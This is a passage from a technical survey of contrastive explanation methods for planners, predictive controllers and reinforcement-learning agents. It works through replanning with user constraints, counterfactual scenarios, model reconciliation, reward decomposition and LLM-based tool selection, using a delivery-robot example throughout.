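The menu comes from a study in which 15 people with no background in planning watched animations of three plans. In one, a family of five crosses a river under rules about who may sail the boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages. In the third, a robot places objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". Krarup and colleagues sorted them as follows.

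| Question | Number asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include A? | 75 | A does not occur |
| Why A in this situation rather than B? | 35 | B replaces A at that point |
| Why does the plan not include A? | 17 | A occurs |
| Why does A come before B, or after it? | 10 | The order is reversed |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period? | 6 | A occurs only within the period |
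| Why does A happen at this time? | 6 | A occurs earlier or later by a given amount |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period? | 2 | A occurs within the period |
| Other questions | 17 | None |

The method can therefore represent 151 of the 168 questions, or 90%. Krarup and colleagues conclude that most questions about plans are contrastive, but this depends on counting a plain "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?". Only 35 questions named another action that the person expected instead. So the study shows that replanning can produce some answer to most questions, but it is weaker evidence that people had a definite foil in mind.

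The participants had also received a detailed description of each puzzle. For two of the three plans, the instructions limited them to questions about decisions or actions, which favours "why" questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the other plan were "why" questions too. People who don't know the situation ask different things. In a study by Penney and colleagues, which Krarup and colleagues mention, people assessed an agent playing the computer game StarCraft, and over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about information hidden from them.

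### What the constraints do to planning time

A constraint removes possible plans, which can make the remaining ones harder to find. It can also make the search easier by ruling out parts that look promising but don't lead to a plan. To measure the net effect, Krarup and colleagues took four problems from each of three standard planning domains: scheduling astronauts' work, stacking crates in depots, and running lifts. For each problem they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types, giving 840 constrained problems, and usually allowed the planner three minutes for each.

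Across problems, the median change in the time to find a first plan ranged from a 60-second decrease to a 4-second increase. The largest individual changes in both directions came from one depot problem that originally took 245 seconds. Forbidding an action there added 117 seconds, while replacing one reduced the planning time to almost nothing. The medians exclude 86 of the 840 problems, for which the planner found no plan in time. A user would wait little longer than before for most answers but would get no answer to about one question in ten.

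Adding several constraints did surprisingly little further harm. In another experiment, Krarup and colleagues added up to twelve random constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. With all twelve in place, the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than the combined effect of many.

The experiments also showed that many of the original plans were poor. On the harder problems, random questions often led to better plans, and in the same depot problem one of them shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85. If the original and constrained plans are both optimal, the constrained one cannot be better, and the difference in quality is exactly how much worse the user's alternative makes the plan. If the planner only finds reasonably good plans, the difference also reflects luck in the search.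 When the user's suggestion gives a better plan, the answer to "why not B?" is that there was no good reason to exclude B.

### When the constrained problem has no solution

Suppose a user asks why the delivery robot crosses the wet patch, forbids the crossing, and gets the long route through the lobby. The user then asks about the lobby and forbids that too. The robot now has no way to reach the door, so the planner returns no plan. In Krarup and colleagues' procedure, the user sees the failure and can go back to an earlier plan or try another constraint, but the system doesn't explain why planning failed.

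A failure may mean that no plan exists or that the planner ran out of time. The difference matters because "no plan works without this action" would be a good answer to "why does the plan include this action?" Questions that forbid an action failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. In the two smallest astronaut problems, all such questions failed, probably because the short plans contained little that the crew could leave out. But Krarup and colleagues had no proof that these problems were unsolvable. When a domain model includes numerical quantities such as fuel, planning is undecidable in general, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

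Krarup and colleagues describe two earlier ways of explaining a failure. Göbelbecker and colleagues look for "excuses", which are changes to the problem that would make it solvable. Sreedharan and colleagues simplify the problem until it has a solution, find the intermediate results that every solution needs, and report which of those results can't be achieved in the less simplified problem. When a user's question causes the failure, Krarup and colleagues suggest relaxing only the user's own constraints. In the delivery robot example, dropping either prohibition restores a route, so the explanation is that only two routes exist and the user has forbidden both.

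### Changing the problem until the plan has a wanted property

An excuse changes the problem so that some plan exists. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* generalises this to plans with a property that the user specifies. It defines a planning problem as P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is a set of facts that can be true or false, A the actions, I the initial state and G the goal. The property ψ is a formula in a temporal logic that can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The user also states which single edits to the problem are permissible. There are two versions:

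- An existential counterfactual scenario is a problem, reached from P by the fewest edits, in which at least one valid plan satisfies ψ.
- A universal counterfactual scenario is a problem, reached from P by the fewest edits, that has at least one valid plan and in which every valid plan satisfies ψ.

Suppose a locked gate blocks the delivery robot's long route, the user wants the robot to stay off the wet patch, and each edit changes one fact in the initial state. Every valid plan currently crosses the wet patch. Unlocking the gate opens a dry route, so an existential scenario needs only one edit. A universal scenario needs two edits, unlocking the gate and putting a barrier across the wet patch. The barrier alone isn't enough because it would leave no valid plan, making "every plan stays dry" only vacuously true.

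The existential scenario doesn't predict what the robot will do, because the definitions concern every valid plan, including ones a planner would never choose. With the gate unlocked, a planner that minimises cost will still cross the wet patch, at a cost of 6 instead of 9. The definitions also apply to classical planning, which has no costs or probabilities, so they cannot express the robot's simplest counterfactual, that it would change routes if the risk of slipping exceeded 25%.

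Counting edits also needs care. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery driver is at a coffee shop and the truck is at a depot. No footpath connects the two, so no plan exists, and the suggested scenario starts the driver at the depot. If each edit changes one fact, this takes two edits, because "at the coffee shop" must become false and "at the depot" must become true. Making only the second edit also gives a solvable problem, but it puts the driver in both places at once. The user has to exclude such cases by adding plausibility conditions to ψ.

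For goals, the paper counts each state added to or removed from the set of goal states as one edit, where a state assigns true or false to every fact. If a goal leaves 20 facts open, requiring one of them to be true removes half of the 2²⁰ acceptable states. That counts as 524,288 edits, though a person would call it a single change. The change with the fewest edits may therefore be very different from the one that is easiest to understand or make.

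The paper then asks how hard it is to decide whether a scenario exists within a budget of K edits.

| Permitted edits | Some plan has the property | Every plan has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Conditions of actions | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP |

Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly in exponential time. Finding a scenario is at least as hard in the worst case, because when K is 0 and ψ is always true, the question is whether P has a plan.

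To show that the problem is no harder for edits to the initial state, the proof tests every initial state within K edits, reusing the same memory. For edits to the goal in the universal version, it counts the goal states that a plan without the property can reach. All of these must be removed, so the answer is no if there are more than K. If there are exactly K, the answer is yes only if some original plan already has the property. If there are fewer, the edits can also add a new goal state. The exception in the table is the universal version with changes to the conditions of actions. For this version, the paper shows that NEXP^NP, which allows exponential time, nondeterministic guessing and instant answers to problems in the class NP, is enough, but not that it is necessary.

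These results show that five of the six versions need no more than polynomial memory, and the paper presents them as a sign that the approach is practical. But the procedure in the proof for initial states may have to run exponentially many tests, each about as hard as planning, so a user could wait far longer for a scenario than for a plan.

### Independent of the planner, dependent on the domain model

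Cashmore and colleagues call their approach explanation "as a service" because the explainer wraps around a planner already in use. It sends the planner a problem and receives a plan, and doesn't depend on how the planner searches. In principle, it works with any planner that accepts PDDL2.1, so a company could replace its planner without rewriting the explainer.

The explainer has to read and edit the domain model to add facts, effects and goals. The user and the planner must also share a vocabulary of actions and objects. Someone who asks why pallet 1 took so long to reach its shelf is asking about the time between two actions, which has no name in the warehouse model. Krarup and colleagues suggest approaching such a question through a series of constraints that push the two actions closer together. Because the method is independent of the planner, it can't answer questions about the search,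 such as why the planner missed a better plan.

The domain model also determines what kind of "what if?" question the method can answer. In a review of explanation in robotics, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) place the work of Krarup and colleagues at the counterfactual level, which concerns what would have happened on a past occasion. But the planner doesn't hold the chance events of an actual run fixed. This makes no difference in the warehouse model, where nothing happens by chance.

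An error in the domain model affects both plans. Suppose the planner assumes a slip risk of 10% but the true risk is 30%. The comparison will still show the long route costing 3 more, although it actually costs 1 less, because the short route's true expected cost is 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10. Checking the new plan against the original domain model can't reveal this error.

### When the user has a different domain model

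People often find a plan strange because their beliefs about the world differ from the planner's domain model. Showing them a second plan from the same model may not help, because they will judge both plans by their own beliefs. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, in which the system compares its domain model with an estimate of the user's and reports a minimal set of differences that, once known, makes the plan acceptable to the user.

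Suppose the user of the delivery robot believes that the slip risk is 30% and that the long route takes 8 steps. On these beliefs the short route costs 10 and the long one 8, so the robot's choice of the short route seems to be a mistake. The robot's domain model has a risk of 10% and a long route of 9 steps. If the system corrects only the risk, the short route costs 6 and the user agrees with the choice. If it corrects only the length, the short route still costs more, at 10 against 9, and the user still objects. The system therefore explains that the risk of slipping is only 10%, and it does not need to correct the user's belief about the length.

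Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give a general definition in logic. Let KBₐ be the system's statements, KBₕ the user's, and φ the statement to explain, which follows from KBₐ but not from KBₕ. An explanation is a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, where ε⁺ comes from KBₐ and ε⁻ from KBₕ, such that

(KBₕ ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

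φ follows once the user has adopted the statements in ε⁺ and given up those in ε⁻. For example, a user may believe that the short route is closed and that the robot can use it whenever it is open. To explain that the robot can use the route, the system puts "the short route is open" in ε⁺ and "the short route is closed" in ε⁻. It does not need to repeat the rule, because the user already accepts it.

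Vasileiou and colleagues list three assumptions that such methods usually make: the system's model is correct, the system has access to an approximation of the user's model, and both models are deterministic. Their work relaxes the third by weighting the user's statements by their certainty. The best explanation then makes φ more probable for the user while conflicting as little as possible with what the user probably believes. Other work allows for a set of possible user models.

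The assumption that the system is correct is the most troubling. If the user has just seen someone spill oil on the floor, 30% may be the better estimate, and the explanation would then replace a true belief with a false one. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by leaving the disagreement open. Their system doesn't need a model of the user, who may end the exchange by deciding that the planner is wrong. They also object that research on reconciliation has concentrated on optimal plans and paid little attention to differences in preferences. If a user minds slipping more than the planner's costs imply, correcting facts won't settle the disagreement, but adding another constraint may produce a plan the user likes.

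### Plans for systems that change continuously

Many machines are hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed between decisions to accelerate. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends replanning and reconciliation to these systems. A web-based tool that Sarwar and colleagues published in 2024 lets users put seven types of contrastive question to either of two planners and compare the explanations. The tool also edits the model and replans repeatedly to look for the best plan that satisfies the user's constraint, which reduces the risk of comparing the original plan with a needlessly poor alternative.

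Sarwar also addresses the ambiguity of a planner that returns no plan. Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so the thesis uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines every course the system could take up to a fixed limit. This analysis can prove that no plan exists within the limit, though a longer one may exist. To explain why a problem has no solution, Sarwar applies model reconciliation and looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. The two prohibitions on the delivery robot's routes and the requirement to reach the door form such a set.

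### Predictive controllers and the price of a limit

Model predictive control applies planning to continuous control. At each moment the controller measures the state x₀, takes a forecast d of outside influences such as the weather, and chooses inputs u₀, …, u_{H−1} for the next H steps by solving

min Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + ℓ_T(x_H), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0

Here ℓ is the cost of each step, ℓ_T is the cost of the final state, f predicts the next state, and g expresses limits such as a maximum temperature. The controller applies only u₀, then measures again and solves a new problem one step later. Together, f, g, ℓ and ℓ_T serve as the domain model. To find out why the controller didn't choose another input, an engineer can fix u₀ at that value, solve for the remaining inputs, and compare the costs.

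The solver also returns a multiplier for each limit. Suppose a heater should ideally run at 10 kilowatts, but its wiring allows only 8. The controller minimises (u − 10)² with u at most 8. The best permitted value is u = 8, at a cost of 4. To find the multiplier λ, we add λ(u − 8) to the cost and set the derivative to zero:

2(u − 10) + λ = 0, so λ = 4 at u = 8

The cost therefore falls by 4 per kilowatt as the limit rises, but this rate is accurate only near the present limit. Raising the limit to 8.1 lowers the cost by 0.39, close to the 0.4 calculated from the multiplier. Raising it to 9 lowers the cost by 3, compared with a calculated 4, and raising it to 10 lowers the cost by 4, compared with a calculated 8. Any further increase changes nothing, because the heater already runs at its ideal power.

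A multiplier above zero shows that the limit is keeping the cost higher than it would otherwise be, which helps explain why the heater isn't running at 9 kilowatts. The multiplier doesn't give the controller's choice under a different limit, so the engineer has to solve the problem again to find it. It also doesn't explain why the controller didn't choose a permitted alternative, such as running at 6 kilowatts. That would raise the cost from 4 to 16 for reasons unrelated to the wiring.

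The size of a multiplier also depends on the units. If the engineer measures power in watts, the same limit has a multiplier of 0.004. The multiplier for a temperature limit has different units, so the larger of the two need not belong to the more important limit.

### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Because the controller looks ahead, the cause of an action may lie in the forecast, and an explanation that mentions only present conditions will then miss it. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22°C with an upper limit of 25°C. The controller switches on the cooling because strong sunshine would otherwise bring the temperature to 28°C three steps later.

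The method combines three sources of evidence. The first is a graph of physical relationships, such as sunshine raising the temperature and ventilation lowering it. The second is the optimisation problem, including its multipliers. The third is a causal discovery algorithm, PCMCI, which searches months of past data for delayed effects, such as heating that follows a fall in outdoor temperature by two hours.

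The program checks five possible reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first one the evidence supports: a safety limit forced the action, the alternatives were infeasible, the action prevents a later violation, it saves money, or it fits past patterns. When several reasons are true, the order decides which one is given, so an action that both protects the crop and saves money is explained as a safety measure. A language model then puts the finding into words but doesn't choose the reason.

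To test whether a limit caused the action, the program solves the problem again without that limit and checks whether the action changes, which gives a counterfactual. It can also simulate leaving out the action and check whether a violation follows, which gives the consequence of a foil. In one example, the explanation for turning on the greenhouse heating at 05:30 is that the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18°C.

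Naagarajan and colleagues compared the method with several others, including LIME, a widely used technique that estimates which features of the current input most influenced an output. For the heating example, LIME's explanation was that the indoor and outdoor temperatures were low. The comparison covered a simulated greenhouse with real weather, the heating and cooling of a building, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in chemical engineering. An automated measure called answer correctness scored each explanation against one written by a person, with 1 the best score. Naagarajan and colleagues also tested the method with each source of evidence removed in turn.

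| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Causal Abduction | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physical graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without causal discovery | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without the optimisation evidence | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |

The full method beat LIME by 54% in the greenhouse, 75% in the building and 14% in the chemical process. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that every source of evidence is essential. The greenhouse results support this, since removing any one source lowered the score by 32–37% and left the method at about LIME's level. The losses in the building were mostly larger. In the chemical process, however, removing the physical graph or the optimisation evidence lowered the score by less than 4%, and removing causal discovery slightly improved the result.

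The greenhouse example also provides little evidence about multipliers. Its controller treats the limits on temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide as soft, so crossing them is penalized rather than forbidden. Such limits have no multipliers, so the program identifies the important limit by removing penalties and solving again.

All these scores are low in absolute terms. They come from settings that Naagarajan and colleagues chose for the greenhouse and kept for the other two applications. When they adjusted the thresholds to each application, the scores rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. The thresholds matter because a solver working with rounded numbers may return a tiny multiplier for a limit that has no effect on the solution, and the program needs a cutoff for treating such values as zero. Experts rated the accuracy of the explanations at 3.29 out of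 5 on average, but they agreed so little that this figure is weak evidence either way.

The method needs the controller's optimisation problem, including its costs, predictions and limits. A learned policy that maps states directly to actions has no such problem to re-solve. Naagarajan and colleagues leave these controllers to future work.

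## Learned policies: comparing the chosen action with the rejected one

To answer "why not action b?" about a learned policy, an explainer has to find out what would happen after b. It can run a simulator, use a causal model, or read the agent's estimates of future reward, usually Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For the delivery robot, the first step of the short route has a Q-value of −6, and the first step of the long route has a Q-value of −8 because the robot's policy would make it turn back after that step. The Q-values show that the robot prefers the first step of the short route, but they don't explain why it does.

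### Running the policy and the foil forward

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* compares two simulated futures. In its example, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on a trap or meeting a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method turns this suggestion into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions:

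Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the learned value and Q_I is the bonus. The method multiplies the bonus by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the present state, so σ sets how soon the agent returns to its own policy.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 2.5 for stepping along the long route. That is enough for the first step, whose Q-value is only 2 lower. The second step needs a bonus above 1, because the Q-value is −8 for carrying on and −7 for turning back. With σ = 1, the bonus has shrunk to 0.92 by the second step, so the robot turns back. With σ = 2, it is still 1.95, so the robot continues to the door. The paper itself bases the bonus on the difference in immediate reward between the two actions. This would fail for the robot, because every step has a reward of −1 and the bonus would be zero.

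The program then simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The explanation lists what happens under the learned policy but not under the foil.

For simplicity, the program can follow only the most probable course of events, but this hides rare ones with bad outcomes. If the slip risk were 30%, the robot would take the long route. The most probable trip by the short route would still have four steps and no slip, so the comparison would make the robot's choice look like a mistake. The paper mentions that the program could instead use the probabilities of all possible courses.

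The method therefore needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment, a hand-made vocabulary, and the agent's Q-values. COViz (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) needs no vocabulary because it shows the user the outcomes of the chosen and rejected actions side by side. Kim and colleagues point out that COViz changes only one step. Someone who asked about the long route would see the robot take one step along it and then turn back.

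### Causal chains from an action to its reward

A simulation shows what follows from an action, but not which of the effects matter for the reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) get this information from a causal graph that a person draws in advance. They apply it to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, simplified to four actions and nine variables. Each arrow in the graph is labelled with an action. For example, the number of supply depots affects the number of army units only when the agent trains marines. The arrows lead to two rewards, one for destroying enemy units and one for destroying enemy buildings.

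While the agent trains, the program stores its experience and uses regression to learn an equation for each variable and each action that affects it. Madumal and colleagues call the result an action influence model. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from supply depots to army units and then to the two rewards. If the chain is long, it reports only the first and last links.

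If the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks instead, the program follows a second chain, from barracks to army units to the same rewards. It also calculates the conditions under which building barracks would be the better choice and compares them with the actual state. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three. The program answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent should have more of them, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer omits the number three, although "I would build barracks if I had three depots" would probably be more useful.

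*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the equations describe the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The paper therefore adds a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent from records of its states and actions. The tree has only as many leaves as the agent has actions, to keep it readable.

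The paper also adds a neural network that predicts a "distal" action, meaning a later action that the present one makes possible. This idea came from 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour written by 30 people, who often mentioned what the agent would do later. A distal explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 army units, and that more marines will enable it to attack.

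Both papers tested their models by using them to predict the agent's next action. The table compares the best of three kinds of regression with the small decision tree.

| Task | Number of actions | Causal equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
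| Walking on two legs | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree does better on every task, though only barely on the spacecraft task. On the walking task it is wrong about a third of the time, so an explanation based on it will often describe a decision the agent didn't make.

The way the program combines the tree with the causal graph is also questionable. In one example, the tree predicts that the agent will build a supply depot because it has four army units and one barracks. The program removes the barracks from the explanation because they don't lie on the causal chain from supply depots to reward. If the agent did base its choice on the number of barracks, the explanation omits part of the reason. An engineer looking for faults would particularly want to know that an agent relies on something irrelevant.

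### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition needs neither a causal graph nor a simulator at the time of the question. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the observation that many rewards are sums of meaningful parts. If C is the set of parts, then

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over C. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the program subtracts the Q-values part by part:

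Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Treating each of the delivery robot's routes as a single action gives the following values.

| | Time | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Long route | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Difference | 5 | −2 | 3 |

With a dozen parts, a list of differences becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the matter. It takes three steps:

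1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. For the robot, d = 2.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d. This set is MSX⁺. Time alone is enough because 5 > 2, so MSX⁺ = {time}.
3. Find the disadvantages that make every member of MSX⁺ necessary. To do this, add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member and call the result v. Then take the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds v. This set is MSX⁻. Without time nothing remains, so v = 0 and MSX⁻ = {slips}.

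The robot's minimal explanation is therefore the whole list. The method shortens the list if the short route also gains 3 on battery use and 1 on wear, and loses 4 by disturbing a meeting and 0.5 on noise. The disadvantages then add up to 6.5. Time and battery use form MSX⁺ because together they gain 8, which exceeds that total. Without battery use, the gain is only 5. The meeting and the slips form MSX⁻ because together they lose 6, which outweighs this smaller gain. The explanation leaves out wear and noise.

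The figures of 5 and −2 depend on treating the long route as one action. With ordinary Q-values, the robot turns back after one step and crosses the wet patch, taking six steps in total. The differences are then 2 for time and 0 for slips, so the explanation omits the long route's one advantage.

An ordinary agent learns only the total value. A stored value of −6 could be −4 for time and −2 for slips, or −6 for the time taken by six dry steps, and an engineer can't recover the parts from the sum. So the engineer usually has to give the agent separate rewards during training and have it learn a value for each.

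How the agent learns these values also matters. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if it were the only one. Suppose the robot can also wait at the start for one step, at a cost of 1. The time part for waiting is −1 − 4 = −5, based on taking the short route afterwards. The slip part is 0, based on taking the long route. The total of −5 is higher than the −6 for leaving at once, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits forever.

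Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a small grid world containing gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out, because its values included gold that it would never collect. In their own method, the program first finds the action a⁺ that is best overall in the next state s′, and then moves every part towards

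r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

The robot now values waiting at −5 − 2 = −7, and it sets off at once. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this method finds the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the network's error fell almost to zero.

They also studied an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Engineers often add "shaping" rewards, which guide an agent during training but aren't part of the real goal. Unexpectedly, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's actions near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The total Q-values would not have shown this.

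In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues built decomposition into a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together. They use it to help engineers find out why learning has failed.

A related comparison stops one step earlier and leaves out the prices. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected amounts of each feature that it produces:

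μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

where φ lists the features of a state. The short route gives 4 steps and 0.1 slips, and the long route gives 9 steps and none. Multiplying by the costs of 1 and 20 gives the decomposed values in the table. But someone who thinks a slip should cost 60 can see that 0.1 slips are worth 6, more than the five steps saved, and that the long route is better by their own standards.

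In 2024, Kraske and colleagues used feature expectations to compare policies under partial observability, where the agent can't see the full state and acts on the probabilities it assigns to possible states. If the robot can't detect water and assigns a 50% probability to the floor being wet, the short route has 0.05 expected slips. The foil must also work without the hidden information. A person who can see the floor may suggest taking the long route whenever it is wet, but this robot could not follow that policy.

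### Saying why a foil fails, in the user's own terms

Comparing returns isn't very informative when the foil is impossible. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, to which they added an attack move. The agent plans to jump over a skull and reach a key, at a total cost of 20. One user asks why it doesn't walk left, which would take it into the skull. Another asks why it doesn't attack the skull. Running the simulator can establish that walking left fails and that attacking has a higher cost, but replaying the failure may not show the user what caused it.

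The user first supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of each, and a program trains a classifier to recognise them. To explain why walking left fails, the program lists the concepts that are false in the state where it fails. It then samples nearby states by random walks and tries the same action there. If the agent can walk left without holding the key, for instance, then holding the key isn't a requirement, and the program removes it from the list. The program uses the concept that remains as the explanation, in this case that walking left requires no skull on the left. If no concept remains, the user's concepts are not enough to explain the failure.

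When a foil works but has a higher cost, the program looks for concepts that make one of its actions costly. It might report that attacking when a skull is on the left has a cost of at least 500. This bound may be too high, because it is the lowest cost in the sampled states and the program may have missed a lower one.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each explanation. In a simplified version with perfect classifiers, suppose a concept starts with a 50% chance of being a requirement for the action, and is then found to be true in all k sampled states where the action worked. If the concept is true in a fraction p of all states, the probability that it is a requirement becomes 1/(1 + pᵏ). With five samples, this is 97% for a concept true in half of all states but only 51% for one true in 99% of them, because such a common concept would probably have been true in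 all five samples anyway.

They tested the method on four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The search found the correct explanation every time. The lowest probability was 0.511, for a foil that failed because of a very common concept. The researchers chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, so that test mainly shows that the search can find the right one in a list of 20. The Sokoban test is more demanding because its concepts came from students who had played the game and were unfamiliar with the research. The students suggested 25 concepts for one variant and 38 for another, and the researchers kept 18 and 32.

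The method needs a vocabulary with labelled examples and a simulator that can start from many different states. It doesn't need the agent's values or network. All the test games were deterministic, so the results don't show how well the method would handle the delivery robot's occasional slips.

### TalkToAgent

All these methods require someone to know which tool to use for which question. TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues built for process control, uses language models to choose the tool. In their test case, a learned policy sets the voltages of two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at target levels. TalkToAgent compares alternatives by running a simulator.

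It accepts three kinds of foil, which Kim and colleagues call counterfactuals. Besides holding an action, such as pump 1 at 2.5 volts, a user can ask for a style of behaviour. The system converts a word such as "conservative" into a number α and applies it to the agent's voltages:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the agent's voltage and a′ₜ is the new one. If the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 4 and keeps it there, α = 0.3 gives new voltages of 2.6, 3.02 and 3.31 over the next three steps. An "aggressive" value of 1.5 gives 5, 3.5 and 4.25, so the voltage overshoots 4 before settling. The third kind of foil is a different policy, such as a controller that switches each pump between two fixed voltages.

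TalkToAgent divides the work among five language-model agents. A coordinator chooses the tool and its settings, a coder writes any new policy as a program, an evaluator checks that program, a debugger suggests repairs, and an explainer describes the resulting graphs in words. The coder can also rewrite the reward function to return its parts separately, so TalkToAgent can decompose the expected reward without retraining the policy, though it needs the reward's source code and a simulator.

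In one example, the level in tank 1 at first moved away from its target, and the user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. In the simulation, the level in tank 1 no longer moved the wrong way, but the level in tank 2 did so more strongly, and overall control became worse. This is a good contrastive answer because it shows the effect of the connection between the tanks, which the user's suggestion had overlooked.

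Kim and colleagues measured how often the coordinator chose the right kind of tool for 90 questions they had written. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5% of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6% without. The smallest model they tested, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% and 85.0% of the time. Most errors were on questions about styles of behaviour, and some of those questions were ambiguous. "Keep the same action", for instance, could equally describe a style of behaviour or request a particular action. GPT-4.1 also extracted every setting correctly.

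Writing new policies was harder. Kim and colleagues gave the system ten requests, repeated the test seven times, and allowed up to ten attempts at each request. The debugger substantially reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts.

These measurements show that the system usually runs the comparison the user asked for. Kim and colleagues assessed the written explanations only through a few examples, so their results don't establish how often the explainer describes the result correctly.

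### The agent's reason or a justification?

A predicted outcome is the agent's reason for an action only if the choice depended on that prediction. Otherwise it is a justification, which can show that the action was good but not why the agent chose it.

Suppose the delivery robot learned its Q-values in a building where it slipped on 30% of crossings. It values the short route at −4 − 6 = −10, where the −6 is for slips, and the long route at −9, so it takes the long route. It keeps doing so after moving to a building where the risk is 10%. A simulation of the new building gives values of −6 for the short route and −9 for the long one, which shows that the robot's choice is poor but not why it makes that choice. The decomposed Q-values explain the choice because they show that the robot is still using −6 for slips.

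We can test this by changing the predictions. If an engineer raises the robot's slip value for the short route from −6 to −4, the total rises to −8 and the robot changes routes. Changing the slip risk in the explainer's simulator does not change what the robot does. By this test, decomposed values are reasons when the agent chooses by adding them up, and simulated outcomes are justifications.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcomes after ordinary training. In their proof, an agent can go up or down and receives a total reward of 2 either way if it then acts well, so the value 2 doesn't show which future the agent expects. This proves less than they conclude, because it only rules out inferring the future from the value alone. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can see where each action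 leads. But a simulator can't recover the experience from which the agent learned its values, which may differ from what happens now.

Yau and colleagues record that experience during training in a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to each pair of state and action, discounted in the same way as rewards. The agent updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value. If both start at zero and are stored in tables, multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, though the maps still gave useful approximations in their experiments.

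The agent doesn't use its belief map to choose actions, so the map fails the test of changing the prediction. But the map does show where the values that decide the action came from, so it is much closer to a reason than a simulation is. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it learned to stop drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going bust, which a simulation with the real odds would not have revealed.

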